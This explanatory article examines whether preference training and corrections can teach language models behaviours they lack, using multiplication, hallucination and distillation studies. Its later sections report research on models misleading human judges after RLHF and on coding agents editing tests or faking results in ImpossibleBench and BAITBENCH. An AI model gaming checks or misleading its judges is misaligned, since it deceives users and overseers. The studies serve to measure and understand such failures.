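# Can feedback teach a language model what it cannot yet do? Learnability limits on correction and preference training

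## What does it mean for feedback to ask more than a model can do?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of writing. Then people or programs judge its answers, and further training shifts the network towards the answers they judged better. This training from feedback turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and it mostly works on behaviour that the network already shows some of the time. The subject here is the harder case, in which a correction calls for something the network never does, or does so rarely that nobody has seen it. Such a correction may work, have no effect, or push the network into some other behaviour. The outcome depends a good deal on why the behaviour is missing, and there are at least four quite different reasons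 why it might be.

### Responses and corrections

Given a prompt x, a language model does not hold one answer y. It holds a probability for every possible answer, and computes it token by token. The network's weights, its adjustable numbers, turn the prompt and the tokens so far into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

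π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a distribution a policy, and "policy" here always means the language model under training. Softmax never returns exactly zero, so any model, however poor, gives the correct answer 14,142,712 some probability after the prompt "4,817 × 2,936 =", although common sampling settings cut off the least likely tokens. It is therefore hardly ever literally true that a model cannot produce the right answer to a single question. But a model can lack the skill of multiplication, which would require giving the right product a high probability across many pairs of factors.

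Feedback on an answer takes three main forms. A scalar reward is a number from a person, a learned scoring model or a checker such as a calculator (a verifiable reward). A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The label only ranks the responses, so a judge can prefer 14,142,702 to 9,000,000 even though both are wrong. A written correction, such as "you dropped the carry from the hundreds column", can show where the error is and how to fix it, which a number or label does not.

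Any of these can change either the prompt or the weights. A user who types a correction into the conversation changes the prompt but not the weights, so the effect ends when the text leaves the context window. A developer who trains on the correction changes the weights, which changes the output probabilities for every prompt, including those nobody corrected.

### From preferences to changed weights

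The standard way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, modelling the reward and optimising the policy. The last two steps are training, and they take place after the feedback is collected.

In the first step the developers train a reward model r, which scores responses. They usually rely on the Bradley-Terry assumption, by which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

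P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training chooses r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing. For the same reason, a reward model trained only on pairs of wrong products learns which is less bad without learning that both are wrong. The formula also doesn't include the policy, so the reward model describes what judges like, whether or not the model under training could ever write it.

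In the second step the policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to be maximised as follows, except that they call the coefficient λ where this text has β:

average over prompts x of [ expected r(x, y) − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x) ) ]

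Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, by averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's over the policy's own responses. The penalty helps preserve what the model learned earlier, but it also discourages responses that the reference model rarely gives. Moving all the probability onto a response that the reference model already gives half the time incurs a penalty of 0.7β, while moving it onto a response that the reference model gives once in a million incurs 13.8β. Razin and colleagues let rewards run from −1 to 1, so no change can raise the reward by more than 2. At β = 0.2, the penalty for moving completely to the one-in-a-million response is 2.8, which exceeds any possible gain in reward.

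Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model.

### Four reasons for a wrong product

Multiplication is a convenient running example because anyone can check the answer. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) notes that production models have improved at arithmetic and often pass large calculations to a tool, so multiplication is not a weakness of the best commercial systems in daily use. The example here is a model that has to multiply unaided, gets the product wrong, and receives a correction.

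A model may be unable to multiply correctly under any setting of its weights, in which case the behaviour is not representable. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied transformers, the network design behind most current language models, that store each internal number in a small fixed number of bits, as low-cost deployments often do. They proved that if the number of layers is fixed and the width is bounded by any polynomial in the problem's length, there are lengths at which no such network writes out the product correctly. These transformers can compute no more than shallow circuits of a class called AC⁰. A network that could multiply could also decide whether most bits in a string are ones, which AC⁰ circuits provably cannot do. If the number of bits instead grows with the logarithm of the input length,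 a fixed number of layers and a width that grows with the square of the length are enough. Written working does not automatically help, since according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) the AC⁰ ceiling remains when the model can take a number of reasoning steps that grows logarithmically with the input. These results describe what happens as problems get longer, and do not give the number of digits at which a particular model fails. Where the limit applies, no reward or correction will help, and multiplying correctly requires a different network or a calculator.

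A model can also fail because training does not find suitable weights, even though they exist. The behaviour is then representable but not reachable by that method. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this clearly in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained a small network, with two layers and four attention heads, to multiply two four-digit numbers. When trained on questions and answers alone, it got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products, and it was no better after sixty passes through the data than after thirteen. They trained another network of the same design with implicit chain-of-thought, which starts with examples that spell out the intermediate products and deletes eight tokens of this working at each stage until only the factors and answer remain. That network scored 100% on held-out problems, so the first could also have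 represented the solution. The first network learned the two lowest digits and the highest one almost at once and the third-lowest later, but it never learned the middle four. A network with twelve layers and eight heads stalled in the same way. The small network reached 99% when it was also trained to predict the running sum behind each digit.

The reason the plain method stalls is less settled. Bai and colleagues blame the long chain of dependencies between distant digits. Wei (2026) replies in a single-author preprint, *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, that the chain comes from writing numbers as a line of text and would vanish if they were laid out on a grid. Both agree that capacity is not the bottleneck at a fixed length. The network that failed also had the correct answer to every training problem, which is much more information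 than a reward or a preference label gives.

A third possibility is that the model multiplies correctly while the correction is in its prompt but makes mistakes again without it. Feedback in the prompt can improve an answer. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model asked to improve flawed responses resolved the issue in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, and a small model went from 26% to 53%. However, *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes models that resist external feedback for reasons still unexplained. Even when feedback fully corrects an answer, the model's weights don't change. A model has internalised a correction only if it later performs the corrected behaviour with no correction in the prompt. The remedy, if there is one, is to train on the correction, which again raises the question of whether training can reach the corrected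 behaviour.

Finally, the model may be able to multiply but fail to do so, usually because it answers immediately. Bolton and colleagues gave small models a bare prompt with an equals sign and room for at most ten tokens, and Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters, got 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that every model that answered without extended reasoning multiplied very poorly, and that results improved only when models were allowed many reasoning tokens, between 5,000 and 30,000 for a single calculation. Bringing out this kind of ability takes a different prompt or a little training, and this is the easiest case for feedback.

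The boundary between an unused ability and an unreachable one is not sharp. Training can clearly reinforce a correct method that the policy follows once in ten attempts. If the policy follows it only once in ten million attempts, whether training can reinforce it depends on how many samples the developers can pay for.

### How many failures prove inability?

Repeated sampling is the usual way of looking for an unused ability. The measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If the samples are independent and each is correct with probability p, then

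pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Chen and colleagues introduced pass@k for computer code in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They draw n samples, at least k of them, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of k-sized selections that contain no correct response. Estimating p, the chance that a single response is correct, from the same samples and putting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives values that are too low on average. With one correct answer among ten samples and k = 5, that method gives 0.41, while theirs gives 0.50. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting several tests of one answer as several samples, because the formula is valid only for independent draws from the same prompt.

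Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, show that a single attempt can be misleading. They gave eight reasoning models arithmetic problems in base 7 and base 10, with fifty problems for each operation and length and 32 attempts at each problem. On six-digit multiplication in base 7, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters solved 14% of the problems on the first attempt and 84% within 32. If the model had the same 14% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 99% of them within 32 attempts, so its chance must vary between problems and be at or near zero for some. A related model with 1.5 billion parameters solved no base-7 multiplication problem of seven or more digits in any of its attempts.

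Liu and colleagues decline to conclude that multiplication at that length is beyond the smaller model, and the observed failures don't prove that it is. A response with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample will be missing from all 32 samples 72% of the time. At 95% confidence, 32 failures in a row on one problem rule out only success rates above about 9%. Pooling the 1,600 failures at one length lowers the upper bound on the average success rate to about 0.2%, which may be too low for training to use but is not zero.

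Sampling also tests only one set of weights, with one prompt format and one length limit. The network that Bai and colleagues trained in the ordinary way would fail nearly every problem at any reasonable k, yet the same architecture with different weights multiplies perfectly. Failure in k samples is therefore evidence that the current policy rarely succeeds, but it gives little evidence about whether the architecture can represent the behaviour or whether another training method would reach it. Success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because enough guesses will hit a short answer by luck. This is one source of the dispute over what pass@k results show about reinforcement learning.

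### Four fates of a correction

Suppose the developers do train the model on the corrected product of 4,817 and 2,936. At best, the correction generalises, and the model can then multiply pairs that nobody corrected. Bai and colleagues trained a network with written working that was gradually removed, and it could multiply four-digit pairs held out of its training.

The model may instead copy the correction only for the corrected case or very similar ones. Even a network too small to represent the general procedure can store a few products. Wei trained several small networks on the steps of binary multiplication for numbers of two to six bits. Five, including transformers, learned the individual training steps perfectly but scored 0% on products longer than those in training. A sixth, built around local rules on a grid, stayed correct up to 4,096 bits. These networks have at most a few thousand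 parameters and are very different from language models, but in both, a copied answer and a learned method score the same on the corrected cases.

A correction can also leave a model almost unchanged. Razin and colleagues proved that when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, training is extremely slow, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. For example, if a calculator awards 1 for the exact product and 0 for everything else, a model that almost never finds the product will get 0 for nearly every answer it tries, so it will learn extremely slowly.

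The most troublesome outcome is that the model learns a different behaviour that satisfies the signal. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which human judges watched flat images of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping on the screen. Something similar could happen with multiplication. In tests by Bolton and colleagues, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers missed the true product by only 1.1% on average, so a hurried judge who checks the size of a number and not its digits would approve most of them. Training on such approvals could raise the reward by making the model better at producing plausible products but no better at producing correct ones. Only a check from outside the training signal, in this case using a calculator on pairs of factors that were not in the training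 data, would expose the difference.

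## What does a model learn when it cannot do what the feedback asks?

If no setting of a model's weights produces the behaviour the judges wanted in every case, training still moves the weights towards the setting with the lowest loss. The behaviour the model learns then depends on both its limits and how the feedback scores the behaviours it can produce. A case small enough to work by hand shows both influences.

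### The closest function available

Suppose an editor approves a reply exactly when its register matches that of the question, formal with formal or casual with casual. Let x₁ be +1 for a formal question and −1 for a casual one, and let x₂ describe the reply in the same way. The editor then approves exactly when the product x₁x₂ is +1. A linear logistic learner has to predict the verdict:

P(approve) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

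Here w₁ and w₂ measure how much a formal question and a formal reply, respectively, count towards approval, and b is a general leaning towards approval. In this formula, a formal reply has the same effect whatever the question, but the editor's rule is entirely about how that effect depends on the question.

The learner minimizes the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual verdict. Each verdict pushes each weight in proportion to (verdict − P) × feature. The verdict is 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and the feature for b is always 1. If every weight starts at zero, P is 0.5 in all four cases, and the pushes are as follows.

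| Question, reply | Verdict | Push on w₁ | Push on w₂ | Push on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| formal, formal (+1, +1) | approve | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| casual, casual (−1, −1) | approve | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| formal, casual (+1, −1) | disapprove | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| casual, formal (−1, +1) | disapprove | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When the four cases are equally common, each column adds up to zero. The corrections therefore cancel out, leaving the weights where they were and the average loss at log 2, or 0.693, the same as for a coin toss. Starting from different weights would not lead to a lower loss, because a logistic learner's loss is convex and so is at its minimum wherever the corrections cancel out.

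Now suppose that 70% of the cases are approved, and that the approved and disapproved cases are each split evenly between the two kinds. The pushes on w₁ and w₂ still cancel, but those on b do not, and b rises until the learner gives every case a 0.7 chance of approval. The loss falls to 0.611. If the learner has to give a verdict, it approves everything, including the cases the editor disapproved, and so agrees with the editor 70% of the time. More verdicts in the same proportions would change nothing. The disapprovals keep b from rising further, but they lower the learner's confidence in good and bad replies alike.

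The average log loss equals the randomness in the verdicts plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the learner's. Training therefore selects the available function with the smallest divergence, and a different loss could select a different function. With four equally common cases, the rule "approve if x₁ + x₂ − 1 is positive" gets three right, which beats a coin toss on accuracy. But if x₁ + x₂ − 1 is used as the score in the logistic formula, the average log loss is 1.00, which is worse than a coin toss, because the confident mistake about casual replies to casual questions has a loss of 3.05.

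Giving the learner the product x₁x₂ as a third input solves this problem. With a weight of 3 on the product and zero on everything else, the learner assigns the right verdict a 95% probability in every case. A network with a hidden layer can compute the product itself, so a language model can easily represent this editor's rule, though it has other limits.

### What a transformer cannot compute in one pass

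To produce one token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Feng and colleagues' impossibility result for multiplication depends on low numerical precision, but a looser limit remains at higher precision. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes this limit using TC⁰, a class of threshold circuits (circuits whose gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on) with a fixed depth and a width that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. Such circuits can approximate any transformer of bounded depth very closely. They can multiply, but under standard but unproved assumptions of complexity theory, they probably cannot decide whether a path connects two points in a graph.

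A simpler example is tracking five cups on a table as someone rearranges them many times. Finding their final order requires composing a long series of permutations. The results in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) imply that a transformer of fixed depth cannot do this in one pass for arbitrarily long series, again under an unproved but widely held assumption. Deepening the network is more efficient than widening it. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a network of fixed depth would probably need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length to solve problems outside TC⁰, whereas a depth that grows with the logarithm of the length is enough to decide whether a directed graph has a path from one point to another.

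The other way around this limit is to write out intermediate steps. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each move has only one move to work out at a time, because each pass can read what earlier passes wrote. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that T written steps let a transformer of fixed depth simulate any circuit with T gates. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts Merrill and Sabharwal's result that, with a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, they can simulate any Turing machine, as *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* notes. Logarithmically many steps are too few to take transformers beyond TC⁰, just as they were too few to go beyond AC⁰. For a family of questions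 built out of sub-questions, *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a solution that writes about as many tokens as the input has.

What a model can represent therefore depends on the form of answer that the feedback favours. If judges consistently prefer bare answers to ones that show the working, they may move the model from a format in which it could track the cups to one in which no weights would let it do so for long series. Like the linear learner, it could then learn only an approximation.

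These theorems apply to formally defined problems whose inputs grow without bound, and most of the behaviour that people try to correct is not like that. An honest expression of doubt, a sound literary argument and a well-judged repair to a program have no agreed formal definitions, and nobody has shown that transformers cannot represent them. When a model keeps failing at such things after training, the claim that it cannot represent them is a conjecture, and there are usually simpler explanations to rule out first.

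### Guesses in place of missing facts

A missing fact is one of those simpler explanations. If nothing in a network connects a name with a birthplace, the network cannot use the question to choose an answer, so it gets the lowest loss by giving the same distribution over answers to every such question. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the single distribution with the lowest total loss on the unfamiliar training examples an intelligent "blind guess". The linear learner's 0.7 is a guess of this kind. The researchers predicted that a model would learn such a guess during fine-tuning and fall back on it whenever a new question was equally unfamiliar.

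They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice examination. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the right letter a low probability before fine-tuning. In one training set, the correct letters for unfamiliar questions were spread evenly from A to D, and in another they were half B and half C. Both resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved towards the mix of letters it had been trained on for unfamiliar questions.

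Kang and colleagues trained a model on TriviaQA, a test with short written answers, after replacing the answers to questions unfamiliar to the model with "I don't know". The model then gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. They trained a control model with just as many "I don't know" labels, assigned without regard to familiarity, and it abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was. The model therefore learned to abstain more on unfamiliar questions only when the labels matched the gaps in its own knowledge.

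Rewards had the same effect. Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the models guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, and when it scored 0, they abstained. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. If abstaining scores 0, answering is the better choice only when the chance of being right exceeds 60%. The models lacked the knowledge to answer correctly under both schemes, and the scoring determined whether they made up an answer or admitted ignorance.

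Forcing a model to learn unknown facts can also damage its recall of known ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model from 2023, about people, places and works. They collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts, and classed the fact as unknown if no answer was right. By this test, 36% of the facts in their data were unknown. (The label seems apt, since even after fine-tuning the models got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.) They then fine-tuned copies of the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

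The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After fifty passes through the data they had learned every training answer, so the network could store these facts and the method could teach them. But prolonged training on unknown facts lowered accuracy on the test questions. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of them correctly at its best stopping point, after five to ten passes, and 25.8% after fifty. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. For a copy trained on facts that the original model got right some of the time, accuracy on the full test hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.2%.

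Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown facts, learning them should lower accuracy by about 4 points. With such a set, accuracy fell by about that much, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after fifty passes. The effect also appeared on types of question missing from the training set, where the coefficients were smaller, at 3.2 and −3.0, but had the same signs. Training on the locations of obscure places could therefore make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

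Gekhman and colleagues infer that the model learned a general habit of giving answers it has no support for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, so some of the errors may instead be newly learned answers given to old questions. Either mechanism would produce the measured decline, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Their practical advice does not depend on the mechanism. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown facts, which barely reduced accuracy. They report that Meta's Llama 3 team has since matched its instruction examples to what the model learned in pre-training.

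Relabelling the unknown facts as "I don't know" also worked, but it reduced the number of right answers. When half the training facts were unknown, the relabelled model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the best stopping point and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% right answers, 22% wrong ones and 41% abstentions over the whole test, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the ordinary model. Relabelling therefore reduced right answers by about 7 points and wrong answers by about 35. Training past the best stopping point also no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, and a plain accuracy score counts the two as equal.

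In longer texts, a model has to admit ignorance about individual claims and can't simply replace the whole answer with "I don't know." Kang and colleagues rewarded Llama 2 7B for each true statement in a biography and penalised it for each false one. The share of true statements rose from 47% to 64%. With a reward model that overrated unfamiliar claims, it rose only to 53%. The improved model mostly wrote less detail about obscure subjects. Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with partly familiar subjects, which are probably the most common kind.

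### Reasoning too elaborate for the student

Worked solutions helped Bai and colleagues' small network learn multiplication, but a demonstration can be too difficult for a model to learn from. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied distillation, in which a developer fine-tunes a smaller "student" model on text from a stronger "teacher". They trained ten Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models from 2024 on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of each student learned from long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that reconsiders its steps as it goes, and another from short solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table shows each student's average percentage score on five mathematics tests.

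| Student | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 |
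| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.2 | 54.3 |

The reversal with size appears in both model families, so it is hard to dismiss as chance, but some differences in the table don't mean much. Two of the five tests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, have only 40 and 30 problems, and each model answered each problem once. A single AIME problem moves the five-test average by 0.7 points, more than the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Li and colleagues also claim that small students learn better from small teachers, but the evidence for this is weaker. The half-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 20.4 after learning from a small teacher and 16.9 after learning from a large one, but both 3-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large teacher.

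Li and colleagues call the pattern a learnability gap and refer to the small models' limited capacity, but their further experiments suggest that size is only part of the cause. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than for the general model of the same size, which has had less training in mathematics. It was also smaller for instruction-tuned models than for base models of the same size. Since the models in each comparison have the same number of weights, the difference must come from what the weights already encode. Li and colleagues conjecture that the small students lack knowledge of the subject.

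Their remedy also changes only the training data. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.9, against 43.4 with short solutions alone and 40.3 with long ones alone. Weights that score 45.9 therefore exist for that network, but training on long solutions alone did not reach them. Bai and colleagues' network failed at multiplication in the same way. The Qwen result does not show that a small student could match a large one.

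The incentive is also a problem, because fine-tuning on a solution rewards the student for predicting the teacher's next word, whether or not the student's own solutions are correct. Li and colleagues found that the words whose rank had changed most were mainly markers of style such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student might learn to use the language of careful reconsideration without learning to find a mistake. The word counts do not prove that this happened, because a student that had learned the reasoning would also use those words more often.

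### Winning approval without being right

In the experiments on facts and reasoning, the training answers were correct. Training on human approval adds a difficulty, because people can approve wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how far training for approval moves a model towards convincing errors. Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, while DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs. The reward models for the story task were trained on human judgements of arguments or on general chat preferences. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because human judges in a pilot study mostly tried a few simple tests.

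After the policies were trained, 35 paid readers judged answers to story questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. Approval rose by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the stories and by 14.3 on the programs, while correctness hardly rose. On story questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, readers' acceptance of the wrong answer rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. For programs, acceptance rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained policies argued more consistently, invented quotations that were more convincing, and wrote programs that passed the judges' own tests but failed others.

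A faulty incentive could explain this result, but for the stories, incapacity is a serious rival explanation. A control experiment supports the first explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness rose and the policies misled people much less. The case for incapacity rests on a fault in the training code that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories average about 5,000 and Llama 2 can process 4,096. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story.

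The policy thus could not find most of the answers, and the reward model could not check them, so only a persuasive argument could still raise the reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policies chose the same letter about 98% of the time, again guessing blindly but now arguing for the guess. The researchers then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

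Wen and colleagues defend both choices as realistic in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that a reward model without the story resembles a human who has no time to read it. The second argument has some merit because some human judges are hurried, but it does not justify withholding the story from the policy as well.

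The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings and ran no study with human readers. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling while the reward rises. When they shortened the stories again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Their definition would miss a policy that became more persuasive at constant accuracy, which was Wen and colleagues' main concern. For the stories, the experiment shows what approval training can do when neither the policy nor the reward model has the evidence, but it provides little evidence about training where both have it. The programming result is more reliable, even though the code also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. The policy wrote more correct programs when the reward depended on all the tests, so it was at least partly capable of correct behaviour.

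### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models programming tasks that they cannot pass honestly. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. In a "one-off" task, a test might require 3 from a function that should return 2. In a "conflicting" task, two tests require different results for the same input. The instructions told the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that was wrong, so it could pass only by cheating. The experiment does not change the models' weights, so it shows how earlier training has led models to behave when they cannot satisfy the feedback honestly.

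GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, which require repairs to real software. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. All three models were released in 2025. Models cheated much less on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5's rate was 2.9% on the one-off version. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also used subtler methods, such as creating an object that compares as equal to anything, or writing code that detects the test and returns the expected result.

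No model could have solved these tasks honestly, but incapacity does not explain the cheating, because every model could have stopped and reported the fault. Small changes in the instructions often made them do so. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones. Strict instructions helped less on the SWE-bench tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let the models end those tasks by asking for human intervention, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it fell much less for Claude Opus 4.1. This option is the programming equivalent of scoring "I don't know" as 0 instead of −3. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks.

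Allowing several submissions, with feedback about failures, raised the models' average rate of honest success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average rate of cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. The feedback that helped models fix real mistakes also helped them work around false tests.

A later paper that uses the benchmark, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), excludes 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting tasks from SWE-bench because their altered test files were broken, for example because they no longer compiled. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the original solution failed the altered tests, but every solution fails when the test file is broken, so broken files passed this check. Since no workaround can pass a test that does not run, the published rates may understate how often models cheat when cheating can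 succeed.

The evidence conflicts on whether models cheat more as tasks get harder. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because a model has to understand a program before it can fake a result. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) covers eight coding models on twenty tasks that were not designed to be impossible, and more of the models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of their ability. Twenty tasks and three runs per model are too few to show more than a tendency. The studies also used different kinds of tasks, since honest work could never succeed in the first study but sometimes did in the second.

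Models also cheat when they have an honest alternative. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on building machine-learning models from data with an optional shortcut planted in it, such as near-copies of the test cases. Judges classed 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, at 76.1%. An explicit rule about valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. *Coding or Cheating?*, by contrast, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones, so a model's record in one setting does not reliably predict its behavior in another. On a *BAITBENCH* classification task whose data held no signal to learn, judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of cases, far below the average for tasks that the agents could have attempted honestly.

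## Why can a reward leave a model unchanged?

The models in these experiments usually had some way to score better, whether by guessing, arguing persuasively or faking a test result. Training by reward compares only the responses that the policy produces. If they all earn the same reward, training has no basis for making one more probable than another, so the weights stay the same even if the network could represent a much better response.

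### How the gradient depends on the success rate

Consider a policy with a single adjustable score θ, which succeeds with probability p = σ(θ) and otherwise fails. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the expected reward is simply p. Training raises θ in proportion to the gradient of the expected reward, which is how fast p rises as θ rises:

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

The gradient is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.000999 at p = 0.001, about 250 times smaller. It is just as small at p = 0.999, but the policy has almost no room to improve there.

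A training algorithm has to estimate this gradient from samples. In the simplest method, a success raises θ in proportion to 1 − p, and a failure leaves θ unchanged because its reward is zero. At p = 0.001, a success raises θ by nearly the maximum amount, but it happens only once in a thousand attempts on average.

Training on a correct demonstration instead raises the logarithm of p, whose gradient is 1 − p, so the gradient is largest when the policy hardly ever succeeds. The table shows how long each kind of training takes to bring p to 0.5 if θ rises continuously at a rate equal to the gradient.

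| Starting p | Gradient from rewards | Time with rewards | Gradient from demonstrations | Time with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 13 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 108 | 0.99 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 1,013 | 0.999 | 7.9 |

With rewards, the time grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, while with demonstrations it grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. A policy that starts at p = 0.1% spends almost nine-tenths of its time getting from 0.1% to 1%, and only about 1% of it getting from 10% to 50%. Its training curve looks flat for a long time and then rises sharply, although nothing about the training has changed. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe this pattern in language models, where hard mathematics prompts stay unsolved for many steps and then are suddenly solved. They count a prompt as solved as soon as one sampled response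 is right, which makes the change look more abrupt.

### Groups in which every response fails

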